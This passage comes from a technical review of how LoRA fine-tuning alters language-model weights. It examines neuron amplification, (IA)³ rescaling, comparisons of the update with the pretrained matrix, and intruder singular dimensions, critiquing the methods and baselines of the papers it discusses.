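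The individual figures for "3+5=" fit the account less well than the averages do. In the base model, 28_3696 is by far the most important of the three neurons, yet its coefficient fell in four of the five fine-tuned models. The value vectors of the two earlier neurons point along its key, so more activity in them should have made it more active. With the adapter in layer 9, both earlier coefficients roughly doubled, but that of 28_3696 fell by 42%. Something else in the stream must have lowered it. One candidate is layer normalisation, which shrinks every component of a stream whose norm has grown.

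The net effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that each neuron's importance stayed proportional to its coefficient. The adapter would then raise the three neurons' combined importance in layers 9, 15 and 19, and lower it in layers 16 and 20. The proportionality is only approximate, so I would not put much weight on the exact pattern.

The base model also answers "3+5=" correctly, so this prompt cannot show how an adapter repairs a mistake. Nor does it test the negative answers that the training was partly meant to teach.

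A simpler, partial explanation for the trend with depth is that an adapter cannot affect anything that comes before it. Neuron 19_5769 therefore has exactly its base coefficient when the adapter is in layer 20, and an adapter in layer 30 cannot change any neuron in layers 0 to 29. The average change over a fixed set of neurons must therefore shrink as the adapter is placed in later layers, whatever the mechanism. This may also be why late adapters show a 28% rise for the top 10 neurons and only 2% for the top 50, since the longer list tends to include neurons from earlier layers.

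Adapters in late layers still improved accuracy, though they amplified the selected neurons only slightly. The improvement could have come from the few selected neurons these adapters could still affect, from neurons outside the selection, or from the adapter's own output reaching the final prediction directly through the residual stream. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no run held the coefficients at their base values while leaving the adapter on.

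### The pruning experiment

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from a pruning experiment. Yu and Ananiadou compared the base model with the layer-9 model on one-digit problems and found the 500 most important neurons for each problem. They then deleted all the other feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31, leaving about 5% of the 165,120 neurons there. Finally, they trained a new adapter in layer 9 of the pruned model on the two-digit problems.

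The pruned model reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the unpruned layer-9 model and 62.9% for the base model. A model that kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached only 17.1% after training.

An adapter can achieve nearly three quarters of the usual improvement with a small set of existing neurons, all with their original value vectors. This supports the amplification account, because it shows that the later layers need no new value vectors and very few of their old ones. The choice of neurons also matters.

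This result does not show that the original adapter worked by amplifying those neurons. The researchers trained a new adapter after pruning, and it may have found a different solution that suited the remaining neurons. They also left attention and the first 17 feed-forward layers intact. Random pruning is a weak baseline because deleting 95% of the later neurons at random probably removes most of what the model needs for any arithmetic. A more informative comparison would keep the neurons that matter most in the base model, chosen without using a fine-tuned model. If that worked equally well, the experiment would be evidence about where Llama-7B does arithmetic rather than about what LoRA changes.

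### Fine-tuning by rescaling alone

Another way to test amplification is to train a model that can do little else. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced a method that comes close. They called it (IA)³, for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". It freezes all the weights and learns one multiplier c_k for each feed-forward neuron, so that the layer's output becomes

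F = Σ_k c_k m_k v_k

All the multipliers start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training can then raise a neuron's multiplier, lower it, or make it negative, but the multiplier is the same for every input.

(IA)³ also learns multipliers for the keys and values in attention. These change which positions a head attends to and what it passes on, which changes the input to the feed-forward layers. Good results with (IA)³ therefore don't prove that rescaling feed-forward neurons is enough.

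In Llama-7B, the method would need 19,200 multipliers per layer, or 614,400 in total, while rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices have about 20 million parameters. But it can rescale all 11,008 neurons in a layer independently, which a rank-8 adapter cannot do.

Liu and colleagues tested (IA)³ on T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model already trained on a broad mixture of language tasks. They fine-tuned the model on eleven new datasets with only 20 to 70 examples each, and all the tasks involved choosing between given answers. (IA)³ averaged 64.6% with 540,000 parameters, compared with 63.3% for full fine-tuning and 62.8% for LoRA with 9.1 million parameters. With so few examples and so much earlier training, it is plausible that fine-tuning mostly had to bring out abilities the model already had.

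*RoSA* (2024), which proposed a rival to LoRA, reported that (IA)³ was competitive on a benchmark with few examples per task but did poorly compared with LoRA on larger datasets covering school mathematics, database queries and video games. The paper attributes this to (IA)³ having too few parameters to fit the larger datasets.

More recent comparisons disagree about how much rescaling activations helps. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*, Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to extract details such as tumour stage from 10,677 pathology reports. Training only the final classifiers, with the rest of the model frozen, gave an accuracy of 0.664. Adding (IA)³, which rescales activations, gave 0.673, and LoRA on the attention matrices gave 0.981. They concluded that rescaling activations is not enough to adapt a general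 model to such specialised material.

That claim may be too strong. The (IA)³ training used a learning rate of 0.0001, thirty times lower than the one Liu and colleagues used, so the multipliers may not have moved far from 1. The small number of trainable parameters is a less likely explanation, because prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors in front of the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged, reached 0.978 with about a third as many trainable parameters as (IA)³.

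Prefix tuning, like attention-only LoRA, can affect the feed-forward layers only through their coefficients, and both methods solved the task. So if (IA)³ did fail for lack of capacity, it probably lacked the ability to change coefficients differently on different inputs. The amplification account allows for such changes, so a failure of (IA)³ counts only against a narrow version of the account, in which LoRA turns each neuron up or down by the same amount on every input.

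(IA)³ clearly did help in a more unusual setting, predicting the brain activity of people watching films. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted large models for this task in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. On their main model, with a simple linear readout, rank-16 attention adapters raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.291 to 0.326. (IA)³ also improved significantly on the frozen model. These predictions depend a good deal on the trained readout, so the result may not carry over to a model that has to produce text.

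Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, compared what fine-tuning methods do inside a model. They treated attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes in a network, and estimated how much each connection between nodes affects the answer to a mathematics problem. They called the 5% of connections with the largest effect the circuit. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA, the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, and new circuits formed.

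The same thing happened with (IA)³, though to a lesser degree. (IA)³ keeps each value vector on its original line, so a circuit can gain a connection without a new direction in the weights. An existing connection can enter the top 5% just by growing stronger. Results about new circuits are therefore compatible with amplification.

### Neuron-level studies of other tasks

A few later studies have compared individual units before and after LoRA on tasks other than arithmetic. None repeats the 32-adapter experiment, and their results are mixed.

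*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) trained Gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model, to answer questions about boiling water reactors, using rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Lee measured the average activation of each unit in the last feed-forward layer and picked the six whose averages had changed most. Five had risen and one had fallen.

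Fine-tuning raised the model's score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, from 0.027 to 0.150. Setting all six units to zero lowered the score to 0.139, while setting just one of the amplified units to zero raised it slightly, to 0.152. Lee takes the joint effect as evidence that the model's new expertise lies in a circuit of cooperating neurons, but more than 90% of the improvement remained without the six units, and Lee did not set six random units to zero for comparison. Much of the gain may also reflect style, because the average answer shrank from 71 words to 23 and stayed short when the six units were set to zero.

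The units may also not be individual neurons. Lee's code reads and changes the feed-forward layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry of that vector is a sum over all the layer's neurons, not one neuron's coefficient, so even a large rise in an entry would not show that a particular neuron had become more active.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) compared a model before and after it was fine-tuned to summarise documents. Activations changed most in layer 5, where about 12% of neurons changed substantially. Neuron 304 changed most strikingly, from strongly positive to strongly negative. This is hard to describe as amplification, since the neuron now has the opposite effect on the residual stream. However, the same doubt applies about which units were measured. If the model uses GPT-2's non-linear function,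 a neuron's coefficient cannot go below about −0.17, so a strongly negative value must have come from some other point in the layer.

The clearest counterexample to pure amplification comes from *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which used LoRA to train models to detect a signal at one chosen feed-forward neuron. The weight changes at that neuron in the up- and down-projections stood out from those at all the other neurons, and were nearly orthogonal to the neuron's original weights. If training had only rescaled the neuron's value vector, the change would have been parallel to the original vector. The paper suggests that fine-tuning created a separate direction to carry the signal.

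This task almost requires a new connection, so it may not be typical of ordinary fine-tuning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. The measurement rules out simple rescaling of that neuron, but it doesn't show whether the pretrained model already used the new direction elsewhere.

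## How the weight update compares with the pretrained weights

A change that is nearly at right angles to one neuron's weights may still follow a direction that the rest of the matrix uses. Comparing the whole update, ΔW, with the whole pretrained matrix, W, avoids this problem and needs no prompts. Hu and colleagues made this comparison in the 2021 LoRA paper. Their claim that LoRA amplifies directions W contains but does not emphasise rests mainly on nine numbers, all from the query matrix in layer 48 of the 96-layer GPT-3.

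### Measuring W along the update's directions

The method starts with the singular value decomposition of ΔW. For an update of rank r, this gives r input directions, which are the columns of a matrix V, and r output directions, which are the columns of a matrix U. The product UᵀWV is an r × r matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the component of W's output along the i-th output direction when the input is the j-th input direction.

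Hu and colleagues summarised this small matrix by its Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖ here, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For any matrix this equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so ‖ΔW‖ measures the overall strength of the update. They defined the amplification factor as

‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖

The factor measures how strong the update is relative to W along the same directions. For comparison, "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also computes ‖UᵀWV‖ with U and V taken from the top r singular vectors of W, and then with U and V taken from a random matrix. The norm of W is 61.95.

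| | r = 4 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W along its own top directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Norm of the update, ‖ΔW‖ | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Amplification factor | about 21.5 | about 1.9 |

Hu and colleagues drew three conclusions from the rank-4 column. The update is related to W, because 0.32 is well above 0.02. It does not repeat W's top directions, because 0.32 is far below 21.67. It also strengthens the directions it uses by a factor of more than 20.

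### The random baseline

The value for random directions follows from a short calculation. Write W in any orthogonal set of input and output directions and it has d² entries, whose squares always add up to ‖W‖². A block of r rows and r columns chosen at random contains r² of these entries, so on average it holds a fraction r²/d² of the total. Taking the square root gives the null baseline:

‖UᵀWV‖ ≈ (r/d) ‖W‖

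GPT-3's query matrix has 12,288 rows and columns, so the formula gives 4/12,288 × 61.95 ≈ 0.02 at rank 4 and 0.32 at rank 64. Both results are close to the published values.

W was therefore about 16 times as strong along the directions of the rank-4 update as chance would predict. But 0.32 is only 0.5% of W's norm. A typical singular value of W (the root mean square) is 61.95/√12,288, or about 0.56, so four of W's own singular pairs at that strength would have given 1.12. W was weak along the update's directions even compared with its own ordinary directions.

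These numbers can support either account. The directions were already present in W, well above chance, which fits the amplification account. But after training, the matrix acts on them with a norm of roughly 7, of which W supplied 0.32, so nearly everything the tuned matrix does along them is new, as the new-directions account would have it.

The amplification factor is misleading on its own because it is highest when the update is unrelated to W. An update of the same size in four random directions would have a factor of about 340. The measured factor is 16 times smaller, which is evidence that the update is related to W. This is the same comparison with chance as before.

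The baseline also complicates the comparison between ranks. Hu and colleagues took the drop in amplification from about 20 at rank 4 to about 2 at rank 64 as further evidence that a task needs only a few directions, since most of the 64 were barely amplified. But part of the drop comes from the measure itself, because a 64-by-64 block contains more of W than a 4-by-4 block, whatever the directions. For random directions, this makes the denominator sixteen times larger. The rank-64 update was also about half as strong overall as the rank-4 update, which lowered the ratio further. The overlap with W fell from 16 times the random baseline at rank 4 to 6 times at rank 64.

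### Sign and pairing

A norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether the update reinforced W or opposed it. Suppose an update maps one input direction to one output direction with strength 6, and W's strength between the same directions is +0.3. The combined strength is 6.3, so the matrix has the same effect as before but 21 times as strongly. If W's strength is −0.3 instead, the combined strength is 5.7, which reverses the original effect. The amplification factor is 6/0.3 = 20 in both cases, but the update amplifies what W already did only in the first.

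The norm also doesn't account for which input direction maps to which output direction. ΔW maps its first input direction only to its first output direction, its second only to its second, and so on, so it can amplify only the connections in W that have the same pairing. At rank 4, these are the four diagonal entries of UᵀWV. The other twelve entries describe connections that the update does not change, but they count equally towards the norm of 0.32. If all sixteen entries were the same size, the diagonal alone would have a norm of only 0.16.

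The opposite error can also occur. The matrix M from the first section sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). An update that reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 1) uses an input direction that M already reads and an output direction that M already writes. But M doesn't map one to the other, so UᵀMV is zero and the amplification factor is infinite. Neither account describes this kind of update well, because only the connection between the directions is new.

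Publishing the diagonal entries with their signs would settle much of this. The norms alone show that the cosine similarity between W and ΔW, treated as two long lists of numbers, must lie between −0.005 and 0.005, so the update is far from a scaled copy of W. The table also omits the value matrix, which may matter more for the task. On a database query task, rank-4 adapters on the query matrix reached 70.5% accuracy, and adding adapters on the value matrix raised this to 73.7%.

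### Agreement between ranks and random seeds

If a task really depends on a few particular directions, separate training runs should find the same ones. Hu and colleagues tested this with a measure of subspace similarity. Let the columns of P be the top i singular directions of one matrix and the columns of Q the top j of another. The similarity is

‖PᵀQ‖² / min(i, j)

This measure is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies within the space spanned by the larger, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. For random directions, a calculation like the one above gives an average of max(i, j)/d.

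"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compares the trained A matrices of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter. Their leading directions had a similarity above 0.5 for both the query and the value matrix, whereas two random directions would average 1/12,288. The remaining directions overlapped little, which may explain why a tiny rank was enough on the paper's tasks. With query and value adapters, accuracy on database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Two rank-64 runs that differed only in their random seed also shared some leading directions, with more shared in the query matrix than in the value matrix.

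Hu and colleagues suggested that the directions the runs did not share were mostly noise that had built up during training. Some of this noise may have been there from the start, because A begins as random numbers. The comparison used A alone, so it could have included directions that have no effect on the model because B maps them to zero.

Agreement between runs suggests that the task and the pretrained model together determine the leading directions. It does not favour either account, because a direction that W barely used could be just as reproducible as one it used often.

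Two adapters can perform equally well and still make very different updates. In *A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices*, Kim, Sasaki and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary LoRA with a version that computes every layer's adapter from that layer's W, using one shared set of trained weights. The second version has a twelfth of the trainable parameters. Both averaged 83.4 on eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model. But the similarity between their rank-8 updates to the value matrices was only 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the layer, against about 0.01 for random matrices. One shared direction out of eight would give 0.125, so the highest figure is consistent with a single common direction, and most layers had less overlap.

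Hu and colleagues also used this measure to compare the update with W. The top four directions of ΔW had a similarity of barely 0.2 with the top 10% of W's directions, which they cited as evidence that the update lies outside the directions emphasised in W. Random directions would score 0.1, because 10% of the directions span 10% of the space. Almost any update would therefore lie mostly outside W's top directions, and this one overlapped with them about twice as much as random directions would.

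### Task-specific directions

Hu and colleagues called the directions that ΔW amplifies "task-specific directions". Si, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Directions*, argued that this usage is inconsistent. In their view, a task's directions should depend on the task and the pretrained model, but Hu and colleagues took them from whichever ΔW a training run produced. Hu and colleagues also described them as directions already learned during pretraining, although the singular vectors of ΔW almost never coincide with those of W.

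Their replacement definition starts from W. Let W* be the ideal weights for the task and ΔW* = W* − W. W's i-th singular pair has input direction q_i, output direction p_i and strength s_i, and its change rate is

δ_i = | p_iᵀ ΔW* q_i / s_i |

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The task-specific directions are the singular pairs of W with much higher change rates than the other pairs.

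To see what these look like, they fully fine-tuned Llama-7B on commonsense questions and treated the resulting weights as W*. A few pairs had high change rates, while most had hardly changed. The high rates were mainly among pairs with small, but not the smallest, singular values. A Qwen model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. This fits the 2021 claim about directions that W contains but does not emphasise, and the evidence no longer depends on a particular adapter.

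However, the results depend partly on how the change rate is defined. Dividing by s_i gives weak directions a higher rate for the same absolute change. The definition also covers only changes to W's existing pairs, so it leaves out any new connection between the input direction of one pair and the output direction of another. Adding 3 to every entry of M shows both effects. The pair with strength 3 has a change rate of 1, and the pair with strength 1 has a change rate of 3. The other two entries also rise by 3, from zero, but are not counted. Si and colleagues left such entries out because any change from zero would have an enormous rate. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the definition therefore covers only one in 4,096 of the possible connections. The change rates describe how fine-tuning rescales W, but they don't show how much of the update is rescaling.

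They then checked whether LoRA finds the same directions as full fine-tuning. Every 100 training steps, they listed the eight singular pairs of W with the highest change rates under the current ΔW. On average, more than 75% of these were among the top 16 from full fine-tuning, and the eight included more than 70% of the top four from full fine-tuning. Eight pairs chosen at random from 4,096 would almost never match, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Both sets of change rates are calculated by dividing by the same singular values, so both lists favour pairs with small singular values. Calculating change rates for a random update would show how much of the agreement comes from the division alone.

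Si and colleagues also built a training method on the idea. After 100 steps of ordinary LoRA, the method picks eight singular pairs in each matrix and trains an extra adjustment to each pair's strength. At rank 32, this raised Llama-7B's average on commonsense tests from 74.7 to 78.4, compared with 81.4 for full fine-tuning. Directly rescaling W's own directions evidently helps, though the ordinary adapter was still training at the same time. The LoRA baseline was also erratic. It averaged 74.7 at rank 32 but 65.8 at rank 64, where it scored 17.6 on a four-choice test, below the 25 expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may come from fixing a badly tuned baseline.

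### Magnitude against direction

The amplification factor has ‖ΔW‖ in its numerator, so it may mostly reflect the size of the update. Si, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Structural Integrity in Parameter Spaces for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning*, recorded both while training a small model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Averaged over all layers, the two quantities rose and fell together. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that a larger update can hold more task-specific information. A simpler explanation is that the denominator changed little during training, which would give the two curves nearly the same shape.

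Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, went further and argued that how well LoRA trains depends mainly on the size of the update. They directed this argument at methods that start the adapter from W's singular vectors instead of random numbers and zeros. PiSSA starts from the strongest singular vectors and MiLoRA from the weakest. The usual explanation for PiSSA's success is that the strongest directions hold the model's most important knowledge.

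To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the starting size of each method but replaced its directions with fixed sine waves, which have nothing to do with the model. They trained Llama-2-7B at ranks 16 and 128 and averaged four mathematics and coding tests:

| Starting directions | Original method | Sine waves of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| W's strongest (PiSSA) | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| W's weakest (MiLoRA) | 21.1 | 21.2 |
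| Task gradient (LoRA-GA) | 27.4 | 23.6 |

PiSSA beat MiLoRA by about four points. The sine waves reproduced most of that gap, so it came mainly from PiSSA's larger starting values rather than from its use of W's strong directions. The choice of directions mattered more for LoRA-GA, which takes them from the gradient on the task's own data. Replacing them lowered its score by nearly four points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to magnitude as well, since those directions produce the largest gradients, but that advantage depends on choosing the right directions.

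All the methods in the main comparison used the same learning rate, except one that trains B faster than A. Zhang and colleagues prove that starting size, learning rate and α are partly interchangeable, so a better learning rate for plain LoRA might close some of the gaps. According to *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026), Yu-Ang Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that plain LoRA matched many of its variants once each method had a well-tuned learning rate.

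Subedi and colleagues argue that the starting direction matters when labelled examples are scarce. They set the initial rows of A to the directions along which the frozen model's activations on the training examples varied most. With 64 examples, this raised BERT-base's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 0.444 to 0.751, compared with a random start at the same learning rates. Its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews rose from 0.571 to 0.769. Ordinary LoRA's initial A was about 70 times larger in these runs, so the gain cannot come from a larger start, but an oversized A may have lowered the random version's accuracy.

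The benefit depended on how well the chosen directions separated the classes. Subedi and colleagues measured how much of the difference between class averages lay within the adapter's starting subspace. Eight random directions capture about 1% of it in BERT-base, and the chosen directions captured up to 84%. Across seven tasks, this share correlated at 0.93 with the gain over LoRA from their full method. The full method also resets A to perpendicular directions of equal length once during training. The gain averaged 6.9 points with 64 examples or fewer and 3.2 points with 128 or 256. With the full training sets it was 0.4 points, and the method won on only three of six tasks.

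These experiments concern an adapter's starting directions, which can change during training. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. W's singular vectors were poor guides to useful directions, while activations on the task's own text were good ones, at least when data were scarce. The model's activations can vary widely along a direction that is weak in W. An adapter that reads this direction would be using information the pretrained model had already computed, even though comparing ΔW with W alone would make the direction look new.

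## New singular directions in LoRA-tuned weight matrices

The comparisons so far were between the update ΔW and the pretrained matrix W. A running model uses their sum, W + ΔW, which may have strong directions that W lacked. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for such directions in their paper on intruder dimensions, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

### Counting intruder dimensions

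Let x_i be the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and y_j those of the tuned one. By the definition that Shuttleworth and colleagues gave, y_j is an intruder dimension if

max_i |cos(y_j, x_i)| < ε

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses, often 0.5. To count intruders, they computed the SVD of both matrices and took the ten output directions with the largest singular values from the tuned one. They compared each of these with every output direction of the pretrained matrix, counted those whose best match fell below ε, and added up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

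Each direction in the tuned matrix is compared with every pretrained direction, not only the strongest, so that directions fine-tuning has only amplified aren't counted as new. A weak direction of W that fine-tuning has strengthened still almost perfectly matches the original direction.

They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with adapters of rank 1 to 64 on all the linear layers. For LLaMA2-7B, they used models that Biderman and colleagues had already trained on mathematics or code. The LoRA-tuned RoBERTa models consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16, and the LLaMA2-7B models had them at ranks up to at least 256. A model trained on mathematics with an adapter of rank 2,048 had none. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, where the criterion is easier to meet.

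Better performance does not explain the difference. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.5% and the LoRA versions scored between 86.8% and 87.4%.

An intruder develops gradually during training, as its singular value grows, it moves up the ranking, and its direction keeps changing. The number of intruders was nearly the same across five random seeds. Training only B, with A frozen at a random matrix whose singular values were all 1, produced far fewer intruders than training both matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values, so a few directions dominate the product.

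LoRA differs less from full fine-tuning further down the ranking of singular directions. In the LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, the two methods looked very similar when the count extended beyond the top ten. The paper attributes this to how much code differs from ordinary text.

Other researchers have found intruders too. *VeFA* (2025) reports them in the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-large on every language-understanding task it examined. The number of intruders in a layer is a rough measure because it doesn't show how much of the update's strength they carry. Counts from different papers are also hard to compare. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), for example, applies the cosine test to all the singular vectors of a tuned matrix instead of the top ten.

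### What counts as new

An intruder is usually a mix of W's singular vectors, and an equal mix of all 4,096 has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a slightly higher cosine, about 0.06, with the singular vector that happens to be closest to it.

A threshold of 0.5 is much looser than either figure. An equal mix of five old singular vectors counts as an intruder because its cosine with each of them is 1/√5, about 0.45. This holds even if the five are the strongest directions in W. The criterion would therefore treat such a mix the same way as a direction that W barely used, although only the barely used direction fits the new-direction account. Adding up the squared cosines with W's strongest directions would separate the two cases, since the sum is 1 for the mix and close to 0 for the barely used direction.

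Mixes of this kind can arise from small updates when singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.05 to each of the two zeros in the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) turns its top singular vector by about 42 degrees, though the matrix still maps every input to nearly the same output. In *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar of the Technical University of Munich checked whether a standard theorem could rule this out in real models. The theorem limits how far the top directions can turn if the update is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring singular values. None of their 9,840 scans of adapted matrices met that condition at the adapter's trained strength.

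Their results also suggest that most intruders resemble some pretrained direction more than a random direction would, because few singular vectors qualified as intruders when the threshold was below about 0.15.

### Rank or learning rate?

Shuttleworth and colleagues connect intruders with low rank because they counted fewer at higher ranks. In their RoBERTa experiments, however, the higher-rank adapters also had lower learning rates. They set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the rank-64 adapters trained at 1/64 of the learning rate of the rank-1 adapters. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates alone produced more intruders. When they fixed α at 8 instead of scaling it with rank, adapters of every rank had intruders.

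Xie and Alanwar varied the two settings separately for Mistral-7B, with α = 2r throughout. They measured the share of adapted matrices with at least one intruder:

| Rank, at a learning rate of 0.0002 | Share with intruders | Learning rate, at rank 256 | Share with intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49% | 0.000025 | 0% |
| 32 | 61% | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 64 | 66% | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 128 | 75% | 0.0002 | 91% |
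| 256 | 91% | 0.0004 | 93% |

Here the share rises with rank, so low rank alone evidently does not explain intruders. Part of the decline in the RoBERTa results may come from the falling learning rate.

The pretrained model matters just as much. With the same training recipe at rank 256, the intruder share was 0% in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama models, and 91% in Mistral. It was 45% in Mamba, which has no attention layers.

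### The strength at which an intruder appears

To explain this variation, Xie and Alanwar asked how strong an adapter must be to produce an intruder in a given matrix. They multiplied the trained update by a number s, which gives W + sγBA, where γ = α/r and s = 1 gives the ordinary tuned matrix. The strongest input-output pair in the scaled update has strength sγσ₁(BA), where σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value.

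Adding a single input-output pair of small strength θ to W shifts each of W's own singular pairs slightly, and none of the resulting singular vectors resembles the added pair. When θ exceeds a critical value, a separate singular value appears above all the others, and its singular vectors point partly along the added pair.

An exact equation gives the position of this new singular value, but it depends on the angle between the added directions and every singular vector of W. Xie and Alanwar simplify it by assuming that the added directions are random. Each squared cosine is then close to its average, and the terms with random signs roughly cancel. For a square matrix with p singular values σ_i, define

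φ(z) = (1/p) Σ_i z / (z² − σ_i²)

The new singular value λ has to satisfy φ(λ) = 1/θ. Above W's largest singular value, φ falls steadily towards zero as z grows. A solution therefore exists only if 1/θ is smaller than φ just above the largest singular value. Calling that point z₀, the critical strength is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀)

(For matrices that are not square, the formula has an extra term.) Dividing by the strength of the trained update gives the critical scale of the adapter:

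s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Suppose θ̄ is 6 and the trained update's strongest pair has strength 4. Then s* is 1.5, so the matrix has no intruder as trained but would gain one if the adapter were 50% stronger. If s* is below 1, the trained adapter is already past the threshold.

Shuttleworth and colleagues had sketched a simpler condition, that the added pair be stronger than W's largest singular value. This is stricter than necessary, because for a large square matrix of random numbers the threshold θ̄ is only half the largest singular value.

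The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires choosing z₀. This value has to be slightly above the largest singular value, because φ is infinite at the largest singular value and would make the threshold zero. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the seven base models, and by more in the other two. These changes are large, given that a prediction counts as correct when it is within a factor of two.

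### How well the threshold predicts

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models. For each adapted matrix, they tried 25 values of s, recorded the first at which an intruder appeared among the top ten directions, and compared it with the predicted value, s*. They had set the passing thresholds in their code before running the scans. The prediction was within a factor of two of the observed value in 82% of the 9,840 scans.

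Much simpler predictions come close on this measure:

| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation across matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold formula | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Each adapter's own median, measured afterwards | 0.83 | none |
| Earlier rule, using W's largest singular value | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average of two versions of the formula | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The second row uses the same number for every matrix in an adapter. It does well because the thresholds within an adapter are close together, but finding the number requires running the scans, and it cannot show which matrices are most at risk. The earlier rule ranks the matrices slightly better than the main version of the formula.

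The last row is the strongest result, though Xie and Alanwar chose this method after seeing the data. Some matrices have a few singular values far above the rest, which make the predicted threshold too high. A second version of the formula ignores those values and predicts a threshold that is too low. The geometric mean of the two predictions was within a factor of two of the actual threshold 98% of the time. On six published adapters trained by other people, which were not used in deciding to combine the versions, the figure was 99.7%.

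The formula is also useful for ranking matrices by risk. Given one matrix with an intruder at trained strength and one without, it ranked the matrix with the intruder as more at risk about 89% of the time.

Real intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar found that about half of this difference arose because the angles between the update's strongest pair and W's singular vectors are not quite random. Most of the rest arose because an adapter has many pairs, any of which can cross the threshold first.

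### Concentrated and spread-out updates

Full fine-tuning changes thousands of directions slightly, whereas LoRA must fit its whole update into at most r directions. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model with the same data and number of steps as the adapters. The updates were spread over the equivalent of about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest part of the update outside W's top directions typically reached only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama, and it stayed below the critical strength in all 420 matrices.

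They attribute the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning to this spreading, but it can hardly be the whole explanation. Because strengths add up as squares, dividing an update evenly among 385 directions makes each one about 20 times weaker than if the whole update were in one direction. But the full fine-tuning updates were 100 to 200 times below the threshold, while many LoRA updates were within a factor of two or three of it, so the fully fine-tuned models had probably also changed less overall.

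Xie and Alanwar tested more directly what produces an intruder by building artificial updates of equal norm for about 24 matrices in Qwen and varying their directions. A single strong pair in random directions produced an intruder in every matrix, and the median strength at which this happened was exactly as predicted. An update with the same norm spread over 16 random pairs needed about three times the scale to produce one. Updates along W's strongest directions never produced an intruder.

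They also put a single strong pair along directions from the middle of W's ranking. A large new singular value appeared at about the predicted strength, but W already had its singular vector. The pair therefore amplified an existing direction in the weight matrix, which the intruder criterion correctly excludes. Trained adapters behaved more like the random pairs, which supports the view that the adapters' strongest directions mix many of W's singular vectors instead of strengthening one at a time.

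### Scaling intruders down

Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that intruders cause forgetting, and their first evidence is a correlation. Across RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates and for different lengths of time, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like the pretraining data. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task. But a higher learning rate makes the whole update larger, so the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of intruders from the effect of the update's size.

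They then changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the intruder with the largest singular value, σ, and its output and input directions, u and v, and formed

W + ΔW + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ

At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. The table gives the percentage change in task accuracy, followed by the percentage of the forgetting that the intervention undid:

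| Model and task | Rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
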